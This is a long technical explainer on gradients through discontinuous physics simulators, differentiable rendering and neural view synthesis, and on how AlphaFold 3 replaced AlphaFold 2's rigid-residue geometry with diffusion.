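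In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) studied how such jumps affect training. They use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to a controller's commands and minimises the average cost. This average is smooth, like the average of a noisy discrete choice. One can estimate its gradient by averaging the simulator's exact gradients over many noisy runs, or with the gradient-free estimate used for the logistic map.

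The two estimates disagree where the score jumps. Suppose a throw scores 1 if the ball clears a wall and 0 if it doesn't, the current throw would just clear it without noise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Raising the throw slightly increases the probability of success at a rate of 0.40 per unit. But in each run, a small change leaves the score the same, so the simulator's gradient is always zero, and so is the average. The variance of these gradients is also zero, so the error can't be detected from it. The gradient-free estimate is right on average, and its typical error with 100 runs is about 0.06.

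Replacing the jump with a steep slope doesn't solve the problem in practice. If the score rises from 0 to 1 over a height of 0.01, the slope is 100, and the simulator's gradients average to the correct value in theory. But only about 0.4% of the noisy throws land on the slope. With 100 throws, there is a 67% chance that none lands there, which makes the estimate exactly zero. If one does, the estimate is 1. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. It affects simulators that smooth out the abrupt reversal of friction when a sliding block changes direction. A narrower transition is more realistic, but it makes the gradients worse.

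Stiff contact and chaos also increase the variance of the simulator's gradients, but the variance of the gradient-free estimate doesn't depend on how steep the physics is. Suh and colleagues prove an upper limit on this variance that grows with the number of time steps times the number of commands per step, and shrinks with more runs or larger noise. The simulator's gradients therefore have the advantage in a smooth simulation with many commands, although each takes longer to compute than a plain run.

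The group then combined the two:

mixed gradient = α × (simulator gradient) + (1 − α) × (gradient-free estimate),

with α between 0 and 1. If only the variances mattered, the best α would be the variance of the gradient-free estimate divided by the sum of both variances. For the throw over the wall this rule fails badly. The simulator's gradients have no variance, so α would be 1 and the mixed gradient zero. Suh and colleagues therefore add the condition

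ε + αB ≤ γ,

where ε is the margin of error of the gradient-free estimate, B is the distance between the two estimates, and γ is the largest error that the engineer accepts. If ε is 0.1, γ is 0.2 and B is 0.4, α can be at most 0.25. The mixed gradient is then 0.30, which is within 0.2 of the true value of 0.40. If ε alone is larger than γ, the method sets α to zero and relies on the gradient-free estimate.

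The table lists their results. In the second task, a ball has to hit a pivoting bar to turn it as strongly as possible. Hits closer to the end of the bar turn it more strongly, until the ball misses the bar.

| Task | Simulator gradients | Gradient-free estimate | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing past a wall | Stuck where the cost is flat | Finds the best throw | Same, with less variance |
| Hitting a pivoting bar | Moves past the end of the bar and can't recover | Stops at a safe distance | Same |
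| Pushing a block, soft contact | Better | Worse | Matches the better one |
| Pushing a block, contact 100 times stiffer | Worse | Better | Matches the better one |
| Sliding a block with friction | Fast at first, then the block slides off its box | Succeeds | Succeeds slightly faster |
| Tennis, 21 controller parameters | Misses many balls | Succeeds | Succeeds slightly faster |

The tennis simulator already computed the exact time of impact, but the first-order method still failed because of the paddle's edges, so correct gradients for each collision were not enough. In these examples the wrong gradients led to worse solutions, rather than to the same solution more slowly. The tasks are small, and the gradient-free estimate may work less well for a large robot with many motors than it did with 21 parameters.

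### What smoothing does to the physics

The best-known remedy for contact changes the simulated world. Soft contact lets bodies sink into each other slightly and pushes them apart with a spring. For the bouncing ball, with a mass of 1, a floor of stiffness k holds the ball for π/√k seconds and then releases it at its old speed. Its final height is 3 − h − π/√k. The derivative is −1, as it should be, but the ball arrives late. For a start at 1, where the exact final height is 2, the results are:

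| Stiffness of the floor | Deepest point of the ball | Contact time in seconds | Final height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.1 | 0.314 | 1.686 |
| 10,000 | −0.01 | 0.031 | 1.969 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 1.997 |

Time steps must be much shorter than the contact, so simulating a realistic, stiff floor is slow. Steps of 0.1 would be too long to resolve contact with any but the softest floor. A stiff floor also brings back the large gradients that softening was meant to remove.

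With a soft floor, fitted parameters compensate for the simulator's error, as the launch speed compensated for the missing air resistance in the first section. If an engineer films a real ball at height 2 after three seconds and fits the starting height in the simulator with stiffness 100, gradient descent finds 0.686 instead of 1. Metz and colleagues object more generally that a rigid-body simulator is meant to simulate physics, not a less chaotic version of it, although they acknowledge that softened contact has worked well in several areas.

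Randomised smoothing changes the objective but not the physics. A controller that minimises the average cost under noise keeps away from edges, as with the pivoting bar, and so loses some performance. An engineer may want that tradeoff on a real robot with imprecise motors. Less noise brings the objective closer to the original, but halving the noise quadruples the upper bound on the variance of the gradient-free estimate, so training may need four times as many runs.

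Suh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, starting with a heavily smoothed simulator and making it more realistic as training proceeds. The last stages would then use stiff physics again, where the simulator's gradients are least reliable.

None of these methods corrects an error in the model. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) specifies that an "unbiased" gradient is unbiased for the objective inside the simulation. If the simulated floor has more friction than the real one, even a perfect gradient trains the robot to walk with the simulated friction.

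## Rendering run backwards from images to scenes

A renderer computes the picture that a camera would record of a scene. Inverse graphics looks for a scene that would produce given photographs. If the renderer is differentiable, gradient descent can search for that scene. An engineer starts from a guessed scene, renders it, compares each pixel with the photograph, and passes the differences back through the renderer to adjust the scene's parameters. Ideally, the result is a scene in which an editor can measure a chair or switch off a lamp.

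*Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) divides these parameters into geometry, material, camera and light. For each point in the picture, the renderer finds the visible surface, looks up its material and calculates its colour under the lights. It then averages the colours over each pixel. Colour changes smoothly with light and material, so the gradients for these are easy to compute. But the visible surface changes abruptly at the outline of an object, which makes the gradients for shape and camera position difficult to compute.

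### The gradient at an edge

Suppose a pixel spans 0 to 1, and a white object in front of a black background covers everything to the left of an edge at 0.3. The pixel's true value is its average brightness, 0.3. Moving the edge to 0.31 raises the value to 0.31, so the derivative with respect to the edge's position is 1. But renderers usually estimate the average from samples. A single sample at 0.5 hits the background both before and after a small movement of the edge, so the estimated value and its derivative are both 0. More samples bring the estimate closer to 0.3, but the derivative stays 0 because each sample is either white or black and a tiny movement of the edge changes none of them.

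| Method | Pixel value | Derivative with respect to the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0.30 | 1 |
| One sample at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 evenly spaced samples | 0.30 | 0 |
| One soft sample at 0.5, temperature 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.05 |
| 100 soft samples, temperature 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.95 |
| One soft sample at 0.5, temperature 0.01 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

Automatic differentiation averages the samples' derivatives, which equals the derivative of the average only if no discontinuity moves as the scene parameters change. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs*, say the resulting gradients are generally too biased to use. The simulated collisions in the last section went wrong in a similar way.

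*A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* (2025) describes how to split the correct derivative into an interior part and a boundary part. If an object of brightness 0.8 covers 0.3 of a pixel and the background has brightness 0.2, the pixel's value is 0.38. The derivative with respect to the object's brightness is 0.3, and ordinary samples estimate this interior part correctly. The derivative with respect to the edge's position is 0.6, the difference in brightness across the edge, and ordinary samples miss this boundary part.

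Researchers have found several ways to recover the gradient. OpenDR (2014) renders the image as usual and approximates only the backward pass. According to the survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020), OpenDR passes gradients to a triangle's corners only from neighbouring pixels, so pixels further away can't pull the triangle towards them.

In 2018, Li and colleagues estimated the boundary part by placing extra samples along the edges. At each sample, the program multiplies the difference in brightness across the edge by the speed at which the edge moves. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) presents what it claims is the first method to handle such jumps in a full path tracer, a renderer that follows light as it bounces around a scene. Wang and Deng's group instead relax the condition for a boundary by counting light paths that pass close to a surface, which are easier to find than paths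 that exactly graze it.

*Soft Rasterizer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) replaces the step that decides which pixels a triangle covers with a smooth function. In a simplified version, a sample at x has coverage 1/(1 + e^(−(0.3 − x)/τ)), which gives the soft rows in the table. The method also blends the colours of several triangles in each pixel, so gradients can reach a triangle from the whole image. The drawback is that the picture itself is blurred, with the same temperature trade-off as in soft sorting. *Rasterized Edge Gradients* (Pidhorskyi, Simon and colleagues, 2024) avoids the blur by computing edge gradients for an unchanged image, so it also works with masks and depth images, which blurring would spoil.

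Even correct edge gradients are local, so they can move an outline but can't open a hole in the middle of a solid surface, where there is no edge to move. *A Theory of Topological Derivatives for Inverse Rendering of Geometry* (2023) therefore adds a derivative for changes in the interior. In its comparison of the two ordinary gradients, shading gradients alone failed to change the number of holes, visibility gradients alone got the overall structure right but not the details, and the two together recovered the target shape.

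### Scenes made of fog and ellipsoids

A scene without hard surfaces has no abrupt edges. In 2020, neural radiance fields (NeRF) replaced triangles with a kind of coloured fog. A network takes a position in space and a viewing direction, and outputs the density σ of the fog at that position and the colour c that it shows in that direction. Gradient descent fits the network to photographs of one scene taken from known camera positions. Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF++*, give the colour of the pixel seen along a ray as

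C = ∫ σ(t) · c(t, d) · e^(−∫₀ᵗ σ(s) ds) dt,

where t is the distance from the camera and d the direction of the ray. The exponential is the share of light from distance t that gets through the fog in front of it.

In practice, the program adds up a limited number of points along the ray. Each has an opacity between 0 and 1, which depends on its density and on the spacing of the points. A point's weight is its opacity times the share of light that the earlier points let through. Here is an example with three points and a black background:

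| Point | Opacity | Light let through by earlier points | Weight | Brightness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Farthest | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The pixel's rendered brightness is 0.713. Its derivative with respect to the nearest point's opacity is −0.57, because that dark point blocks brighter ones behind it. If the pixel's brightness in the photograph is 0.77, gradient descent lowers the nearest point's opacity, and the match is exact when that opacity reaches zero. Opacity represents shape as a smooth quantity, so no separate step decides what is visible.

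Gaussian splatting, published in 2023, describes a scene with many fuzzy ellipsoids called Gaussians. Each has a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can depend on the viewing direction. The renderer projects them onto the image and blends them from front to back, much like the points in the table.

*LagerNVS* (Szymanowicz, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls both NeRFs and Gaussians explicit representations, because they assign properties such as opacity to locations in space. Gaussians are easier to edit, since a person can select the ones that make up a chair and move or delete them. No single weight in a NeRF belongs to the chair, so the editor has to work on the network's output, for example by setting the density inside a box to zero. Neither representation stores light sources separately. The colours in both record the light that leaves each point, including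 shadows and reflections, so an editor can't switch off a lamp, and moving the chair leaves its shadow behind on the floor.

### What photographs leave undecided

A renderer with separate lights and materials lets a user edit each one, but photographs may not determine their values. Suppose a patch of wall has brightness 0.4 in a photograph, and the renderer multiplies the wall's reflectance by the strength of the light. If the reflectance starts at 0.5 and the light at 0.6, gradient descent in small steps takes them to 0.59 and 0.68. If they start at 0.9 and 0.3, it takes them to 0.95 and 0.42. Both solutions reproduce the photograph, but under a new lamp of strength 1, the wall has brightness 0.59 in the first and 0.95 in the second.

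More photographs under the same lamp don't help separate reflectance from light. Even photographs under several lamps leave a common scale factor undetermined, because halving every reflectance and doubling the brightness of every lamp gives the same images. Reflectance and light are not separately identifiable here, just as launch speed and gravity were not in the first section. A grey card of known reflectance in the scene would determine the factor.

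Colour can also compensate for errors in shape. Suppose two cameras photograph a striped wall two metres away, and the model wrongly places the wall at one metre. The left camera's line of sight through a point on the false wall reaches a red stripe on the real one, while the right camera's line through the same point reaches a blue stripe. Because NeRF's colours can depend on viewing direction, the model can make the point red from the left and blue from the right, and so reproduce both images correctly.

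A model can reproduce its training pictures with the wrong shape, so a low training loss doesn't show that the shape is even roughly right. Zhang and Riegler's group call this the shape-radiance ambiguity, and they demonstrated it with a toy bulldozer. They forced the density to form a sphere and trained only the colours on 50 pictures of the bulldozer. The model reproduced those pictures very well but failed on new views.

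NeRF normally avoids such solutions, and the group gives two related reasons. A wrong shape needs colours that change rapidly with direction, which a network of limited size has difficulty representing. NeRF's network also receives direction only near its end and in a coarse encoding, so its colours tend to change slowly with direction. When the group treated direction the same way as position, image quality on three laboratory scenes fell by 2.2 to 4.9 decibels (a drop of three means roughly double the squared error) for new views between the training cameras, and by 2.2 to 6.8 decibels for views outside them.

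The network's layout therefore favours the right shape but doesn't guarantee it. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) turns a trained NeRF into a surface and shows that the surface has visible artefacts, especially where colour depends strongly on direction. It concludes that such models need additional constraints to be a complete method for 3D reconstruction.

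Fang, Song and colleagues (2023) propose one such constraint in *Reducing Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in Radiance Fields with a Closed-Form Color Estimation Method*. They compute colours from the density field with a formula instead of the trained colour network, then use the rendered result to correct the density. This leaves the colour network much less able to compensate for a wrong shape. They report that the density field improved both visibly and by measurement.

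### View synthesis without a 3D scene

If the aim is only to produce new pictures, a network may not need to reconstruct the scene at all. *LVSM* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) trains a transformer to go straight from a few photographs to a new view. The model cuts the photographs into patches and adds six numbers per pixel that describe that pixel's line of sight. For the new view, it receives only the lines of sight and outputs the colours. It has no density, surface or rendering formula. One version first compresses the photographs into a fixed number of learned vectors, while the other, called decoder-only, skips this step.

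The table compares models that produce a new view from two photographs on RealEstate10K, a collection of property videos. The first three models output Gaussians, which a standard renderer turns into a picture.

| Model | Built-in 3D structure | Image quality in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| pixelSplat | Gaussians | 26.09 |
| MVSplat | Gaussians | 26.39 |
| GS-LRM | Gaussians | 28.10 |
| LVSM, learned vectors | None | 28.58 |
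| LVSM, decoder-only | None | 29.67 |
| SVSM (2026) | None | 30.01 |
| LagerNVS (2026) | None, but its encoder first learned geometry | 31.39 |

Jin and colleagues trained their largest models on 64 graphics cards for three to seven days, but a small version trained on one card still reached 27.66 and beat MVSplat. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) introduced SVSM in *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers*, using about half of LVSM's training computation. But SVSM needs more data. Based on their fitted curves, a tenfold increase in computation requires about three times as many training examples for SVSM, compared with about twice as many for LVSM.

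Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how much data such models need in *The Less You Depend, The More You Learn*. They retrained models with and without built-in structure on four subsets of RealEstate10K, again measuring quality in decibels.

| Model | 1,202 scenes | 4,121 scenes | 16,449 scenes | 66,033 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVSplat: Gaussians, known cameras | 25.24 | 26.06 | 26.38 | 26.45 |
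| LVSM: no structure, known cameras | 25.67 | 26.52 | 27.11 | 27.60 |
| NoPoSplat: Gaussians, unknown input cameras | 25.09 | 25.33 | 25.43 | 25.46 |
| PT-LVSM: no structure, unknown input cameras | 20.80 | 22.92 | 24.54 | 26.00 |
| UP-LVSM: no structure, no camera labels | 21.03 | 23.97 | 26.90 | 28.82 |

Wang and Li's group conclude that built-in structure helps a model when data are scarce and limits it when data are plentiful. The evidence that it limits models is good, since the Gaussian models barely improve after 16,449 scenes. The evidence that it helps is clear only when the input cameras are unknown. With known cameras, LVSM already had a smaller squared error than MVSplat at 1,202 scenes, although MVSplat did better on two other measures of image quality. On another dataset, none of the three structure-free models learned successfully from about 200 scenes.

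*LagerNVS* still benefited from geometry as a starting point. Szymanowicz and colleagues began with the encoder of VGGT, a network already trained to predict 3D shape, and discarded the parts that output the shape. In a smaller test, this improved quality by about three decibels over random weights, while an encoder pretrained on ordinary images improved it by only 0.1. They then trained the encoder together with a new decoder that produces the picture. Freezing the encoder lowered quality by about two decibels, probably because VGGT had learned to ignore reflections and other features of appearance. Kim and colleagues also had to put some geometry back into their model, SVSM. With four input photographs, it soon stopped benefiting from more computation, and it benefited again only after they built the relative positions of the cameras into its attention layers.

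### What is no longer readable

A NeRF represents a table's shape in a form that a person can inspect, though the shape may be wrong. It uses the same density for every view, so all its pictures show the same geometry. SVSM computes each picture separately from the encoded photographs, and nothing in its design ensures that two pictures place the table's leg at the same point in the scene. To measure the table with SVSM, a person would have to render several views and reconstruct the shape from them.

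These networks seem to learn something about geometry. Wang and Li's group tested whether UP-LVSM's internal features match the same point across photographs. For large changes in viewpoint, UP-LVSM matched 8.2% of points correctly and DINOv2, a general image network, matched 8.0%. *GLoD-LVSM* (2026) gives the network anchors, which are movable points in the scene. Training on new views alone drew the anchors towards surfaces and produced depth that was consistent across photographs. The evidence for this is pictures made after some processing of the raw depth.

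When a model also has to work out the cameras, it can be hard to request a specific view. UP-LVSM describes the camera for a new view with seven numbers, which it derives from the target picture during training. These resemble a position and an orientation but belong to a learned space, so a person can't simply ask for a view from one metre to the left. To make the camera controllable, Wang and Li's group had to fine-tune the model with a linear map from real camera positions, using 1,202 labelled scenes. This lowered quality only from 28.82 to 28.41 decibels.

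Camera parameters can also end up encoding information about something other than the camera. Prestel, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *RayDer* that a model trained on video could use them to store the order of the frames. If the model sees many frames, it can fill in a missing one just by knowing that it falls between, say, the fourth and the sixth. In videos with moving objects, the model also tended to encode the objects' movement in the camera parameters, and training became unstable.

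They gave the model a separate vector for anything that changes over time, and randomly blanked it during training so the renderer wouldn't rely on it. To remove the shortcut, they trained the model to predict views in random order from as little as one photograph. In a test of whether camera estimates carry over between scenes, the second change raised the share of rotations correct to within 10 degrees from 70.1% to 84.4%. The better training task restored much of the intended meaning of the camera estimates without any camera labels.

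### Networks that still output geometry

Other researchers dropped the hand-written reconstruction steps but kept outputs that people can interpret. *Visual Geometry Transformer in the Wild* (2026) describes how VGGT takes several photographs and outputs the camera's parameters, a depth map, a map of 3D points and a confidence estimate for each one. A person can check the depth with a tape measure, or check whether the camera and depth map imply the same points as the point map. *VG3R* (2026) notes that VGGT and its relatives train on many datasets with 3D labels, which tie each output to the quantity it is meant to represent. *ForeSplat* (2026) points out that these models can't directly produce new views without a suitable renderer.

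Named outputs can still be inaccurate. The usual error on DTU, a set of laboratory objects with scanned shapes, averages the distance from the predicted points to the true surface and the distance from the true surface to the predicted points. *BridgeMVS* (2026) reports an error of 0.382 millimetres for VGGT and 1.235 for a newer network, Depth Anything 3. Its own method, which matches patches between photographs from known camera positions, reaches 0.268. Giving Depth Anything 3 the true cameras lowered its error only to 1.210. The comparison is not quite fair to either side, because the networks don't need known cameras, but the evaluation rescaled their depths to fit the true depths.

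Classical reconstruction, by contrast, triangulates only the points it can match between photographs, so its positions are accurate but it leaves gaps. In *Refin3R*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) use these points to correct a network's dense point maps, and spread the corrections to areas where the classical method found nothing. They report more accurate points than the networks alone or earlier ways of combining the two, including on images of people and surgery, which differ from the training data.

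## Protein geometry in AlphaFold 2 and its removal in AlphaFold 3

The networks at the end of the last section output 3D points that can form impossible shapes. Chemists know part of a protein's shape in advance, such as its bond lengths and the angles between bonds. DeepMind built some of this knowledge into AlphaFold 2's network. Three years later, AlphaFold 3 replaced that part of the network with a general-purpose generator.

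### The task

Biochemists call the linked amino acids in a protein residues. Every residue has the same three backbone atoms in order, a nitrogen and two carbons. A side chain, different for each of the 20 types of amino acid, is attached to the middle atom. The peptide bond joins the last backbone atom of one residue to the first of the next. The task is to predict the position of every non-hydrogen atom from the sequence of residues. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 proteins, compared with billions of known sequences.

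Researchers compare methods for predicting protein structure every two years in CASP, a blind test on newly solved structures. Zhou, Litfin and Zhan (2023), in *3 = 1 + 2*, trace scores on the hardest targets, where a score above 85 out of 100 counts as experimental accuracy. The trend rose from about 27 in 1996 to about 32 in 2016. The first AlphaFold scored about 65 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 85 in 2020.

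The first AlphaFold was a pipeline in which a network predicted the distances between residues and the backbone angles, the engineers converted these into a score, and a separate procedure moved the atoms to improve the score. In AlphaFold 2, the network outputs the atom positions directly, so the whole network is trained on the error in those positions. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error at CASP was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

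Most of AlphaFold 2 is the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks that processes an alignment of related proteins and a table with one entry for every pair of residues. For the table to describe a real shape, its distances must obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from residue A to residue C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The Evoformer updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, which makes consistent tables easier to learn but doesn't enforce the rule. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper and had built an earlier predictor called RGN, drew on this design in his blog post *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) to argue that engineers should put geometric knowledge into the paths along which information flows, instead of imposing it as a constraint.

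### Residues as free-floating triangles

The last part of the network, the structure module, does impose some geometry. It treats the three backbone atoms of each residue as a rigid triangle with its own position and orientation, called a frame. If an atom has position p within the triangle, its position in space is

x = Rp + t,

where R is a rotation and t a shift. The network predicts R and t for every residue, as well as the angles by which parts of the side chain turn around their bonds. Since turning and shifting a rigid body can't stretch it, the bond lengths and angles within a residue stay correct whatever the network outputs. A rotation also can't turn a left hand into a right hand, so a residue can't become its own mirror image.

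No such rule connects one residue to the next. All the triangles start at the same point with the same orientation, and then move independently. Jumper and colleagues call this a "residue gas". They observed that the network frequently breaks the chain while building the structure, and they allowed this because it lets the network refine every part of the protein at once.

Two earlier systems, RGN and NEMO, kept the chain intact by building it residue by residue from predicted angles. A one-degree error near the start then moves an atom 100 ångströms away by about 1.7 ångströms, and later errors add to it. AlphaFold 2 treats residues as independent triangles, so a wrong rotation affects only its own residue. Zhou and colleagues think this choice probably helped AlphaFold 2 avoid accumulating errors and getting stuck in poor solutions. So AlphaFold 2 had itself given up the guarantee of an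 unbroken chain to make training easier.

### Attention between points in space

The structure module refines the triangles in eight rounds that share the same weights. In each round, the residues exchange information by invariant point attention. Attention is the standard mechanism by which one element of a network takes a weighted average of information from the others. Here, every residue also produces a few points in space, fixed relative to its own triangle. Some are query points, which mark where it looks for information, and others are key points, which other residues' queries can match. In simplified form, residue i gives residue j a weight proportional to

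exp(m(i, j) + b(i, j) − c·|qᵢ − kⱼ|²),

where m is an ordinary learned match, b comes from the pair table, qᵢ is a query point, kⱼ a key point, and c a learned number that can't be negative.

Suppose a query point lies at (5, 0, 0), and two other residues have key points at (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 4). The squared distances are 1 and 16. With c = 0.5 and the other terms equal, the nearer residue gets more than 99.9% of the attention weight. Rotating the whole protein moves all the points together, so the distances and attention weights stay the same. The network then moves each triangle relative to its own frame, so the predicted shape turns with the protein, whatever the values of the network's learned parameters.

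### A loss that detects mirror images

A loss that compared only the distances between atoms would not penalize a mirror image, because reflection preserves every distance. If an atom should be 2 ångströms above the plane of a residue's triangle and the network puts it at the mirrored point 2 ångströms below, its distances to the three corners are unchanged.

AlphaFold 2's main loss, the frame-aligned point error, compares positions as seen from each residue. For a frame k and an atom i, the error is

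|Rₖ⁻¹(xᵢ − tₖ) − the same quantity in the true structure|.

The loss averages this error over all pairs of frames and atoms, and caps large errors. In the example, the atom's height above the triangle is −2 instead of 2, so the error is 4 ångströms. The loss also penalizes wrong orientation. If a triangle is turned by 10 degrees, an atom 20 ångströms away appears about 3.5 ångströms from its correct place relative to the triangle, even if the positions of both are right.

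The table shows what each property of the output depends on.

| Property | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Bond lengths and angles within a residue | Rigid parts, for any weights |
| Handedness of each residue | Rigid parts, for any weights |
| Same shape whichever way the protein is turned | Point attention and local moves, for any weights |
| Handedness of the whole fold | Mainly the frame-aligned error |
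| Correct bonds between residues | A penalty late in training, then physical relaxation |
| No overlapping atoms | The same penalty and relaxation |

After the network has finished, a separate relaxation program moves the atoms by gradient descent to lower their energy, which it computes with Amber, a standard set of formulas for the forces between atoms. Only this step enforces the peptide bonds exactly. Jumper and colleagues found that it removes violations of chemical rules without improving accuracy on the usual measures. A structure can therefore score well while breaking these rules, so accuracy and validity have to be measured separately.

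### What the ablations removed

Jumper and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaFold 2 mattered by training versions with a component missing, which is called ablation. They compared each version with the average of three full versions on 87 CASP domains and 2,261 other protein chains. One of the components was recycling, which feeds the network's output back in as input and runs the network again, normally three more times.

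Removing invariant point attention made little difference as long as recycling remained, but removing both lowered accuracy considerably, especially for proteins with few known relatives. The first result shocked AlQuraishi, since researchers had expected invariant point attention to be central. He also read the plot of the results as showing almost no loss when recycling alone was removed, but a reader of his post objected that it shows a large drop.

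The network without point attention still predicted a rotation and a shift for each residue, directly from the vector the Evoformer had computed for that residue. The ablation therefore shows that the network could work without attention over positions in space, but it doesn't show that the network could work without treating residues as rigid bodies.

AlQuraishi's explanation is that point attention and recycling overlap, since both improve a rough structure. He considers point attention more efficient. It uses only eight small layers with shared weights, while recycling runs the 48-block Evoformer three more times.

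The alignments show the same kind of redundancy. When Jumper and colleagues reran the CASP proteins without BFD, one of the large sequence databases AlphaFold 2 searches for related proteins, mean accuracy fell by 0.4 points out of 100. It fell by 0.7 without MGnify, another such database, and by 6.1 without both, with a few proteins losing more than 20 points. Accuracy dropped substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, but sequences beyond about 100 added little.

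These results suggest that much of the accuracy came from evolutionary data and the network that processes it. To see how the shape develops, Jumper and colleagues froze AlphaFold 2 and trained a separate structure module to read out a shape after each Evoformer block. For one easy protein, the final fold appeared within the first few blocks. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the fold changed several times and needed nearly all the blocks. In both cases, most of the folding happens before the structure module starts, which helps explain why simplifying that module reduces accuracy so little.

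### What AlphaFold 3 put in its place

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) set out to predict complexes of proteins with other proteins, DNA, RNA or ligands (small molecules such as drugs). Rigid triangles and side-chain angles suit the 20 amino acids, but a ligand can have almost any arrangement of atoms, so each kind of ligand would need its own rules. The group had also found that removing most of the structure module's complexity from AlphaFold 2 had only a modest effect on accuracy. Finally, they wanted to eliminate the penalties for chemical violations, which had needed careful tuning.

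AlphaFold 3 predicts raw atom coordinates with a diffusion model, a type of model also used to generate images. During training, the program adds random noise to the true coordinates, and the network learns to recover them. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

For example, suppose an atom lies 1.5 ångströms to the left or to the right of its neighbour, with equal probability. A network that gives a single answer and minimises the squared error predicts the average, which puts the atom on top of its neighbour. Under diffusion, the network sees a noisy position y and its best estimate is

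1.5 × tanh(1.5y/σ²),

where σ is the size of the noise. If y is 0.9 and σ is 3, the estimate is 0.22, close to the average, because the noise hides the side. If σ is 0.5, the estimate is 1.50. As the noise falls, the sample settles on one side at the right distance. Abramson and colleagues give this as the reason why AlphaFold 3 can manage without torsion angles or violation penalties, since each sample has sharp local geometry even where the network is uncertain about the overall position.

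AlphaFold 3's diffusion module has no frames and no built-in rotational symmetry. Training presents the molecules in random positions and orientations, so the network has to learn that turning a molecule doesn't change its shape. It also trains on one denoising step at a time, so no gradient has to pass through the whole sampling run. This made the confidence estimate harder to train, because it requires a finished structure. Abramson and colleagues solved this by running a quick version of the full sampling run during training.

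AlphaFold 3 learned local geometry quickly. Measures of accuracy within a single chain reached 97% of their maximum within the first 20,000 training steps, while accuracy where two proteins meet took 60,000 steps to reach that level. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* (2024) fairly describes the new structure module as dropping "almost everything that was believed to make AlphaFold2 successful". However, AlphaFold 3 kept an important part of the old design, the geometric pattern in the flow of information. Its block for the alignment is much smaller, but its pair table still passes through 48 blocks, and the processing inside them is largely unchanged.

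### Gains on ligands and complexes

Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3's ligand predictions on PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein–ligand structures, using a version of the model trained only on older data. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand's atoms are typically within 2 ångströms of their true positions once the predicted and true binding pockets are aligned. AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed Vina, a classical docking program, although Vina received information from the solved protein structure that a real user wouldn't have. It also beat RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which, like AlphaFold 3, receives only the sequence and the ligand's formula.

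AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than specialised networks on complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA, and more accurate than the previous AlphaFold on protein complexes, particularly antibodies bound to their targets. The antibody results used the best-ranked prediction from 1,000 random starts, and accuracy was still rising at 1,000. On RNA from the 2022 CASP, AlphaFold 3 beat the best fully automatic entry but not the best entry that had help from human experts. Sugars attached to proteins remained difficult. On experimental data of all qualities, the model placed 46.1% of single sugars and 42.1% of sugar chains correctly.

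These comparisons don't isolate the effect of removing the geometry, because the Evoformer, the training data and the training procedure changed at the same time. But they show that a system without rigid residues can predict protein structures at least as well as one with them. Accuracy on single protein chains rose significantly, even though AlphaFold 2's geometry was designed for them.

### Chemical errors

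AlphaFold 3 sometimes makes errors that AlphaFold 2's rigid residues ruled out. Abramson and colleagues report that 4.4% of its PoseBusters predictions have the wrong handedness, although the model receives a reference structure with the correct handedness for each molecule. In one example, it predicted the alpha form of a sugar instead of the beta form, which differs in the arrangement around a single carbon atom.

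This rate was measured with a countermeasure in place. For each complex, the program generated 25 candidates, ranked them by expected accuracy, and divided a candidate's score by 100 if its ligand had the wrong handedness or overlapped the protein. A candidate with the wrong handedness could rank first only if practically all 25 had one of these faults. If each candidate failed independently one time in ten, that would almost never happen, so the remaining errors must come from molecules that the model repeatedly gets wrong. Generating more candidates would therefore probably help little.

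| Error | Countermeasure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong handedness | Reference structures as input, penalty in ranking | 4.4% on PoseBusters |
| Overlapping atoms, sometimes whole chains | Penalty in ranking | Almost only in protein–DNA or protein–RNA complexes with over 100 nucleotides and over 2,000 residues in total |
| Invented order in disordered regions | Training on older AlphaFold predictions, ranking term for exposed surface | Greatly reduced; usually marked as low confidence |

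AlphaFold 3's diffusion model always produces a definite, plausible-looking structure. This keeps bonds sharp, but it can also turn a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape into a compact fold. AlphaFold 2 drew such stretches as long ribbons, which a biologist could recognise at a glance. Abramson and colleagues trained AlphaFold 3 to draw ribbons too by adding structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer to its training data. AlphaFold-Multimer is a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes and still has the old geometry.

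The confidence score is then the user's main warning that a prediction may be inaccurate. For AlphaFold 2, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual accuracy on 10,795 chains. This correlation holds for ordinary inputs but may not hold for alignments optimised to raise the score, such as those in Petti and colleagues' experiment.

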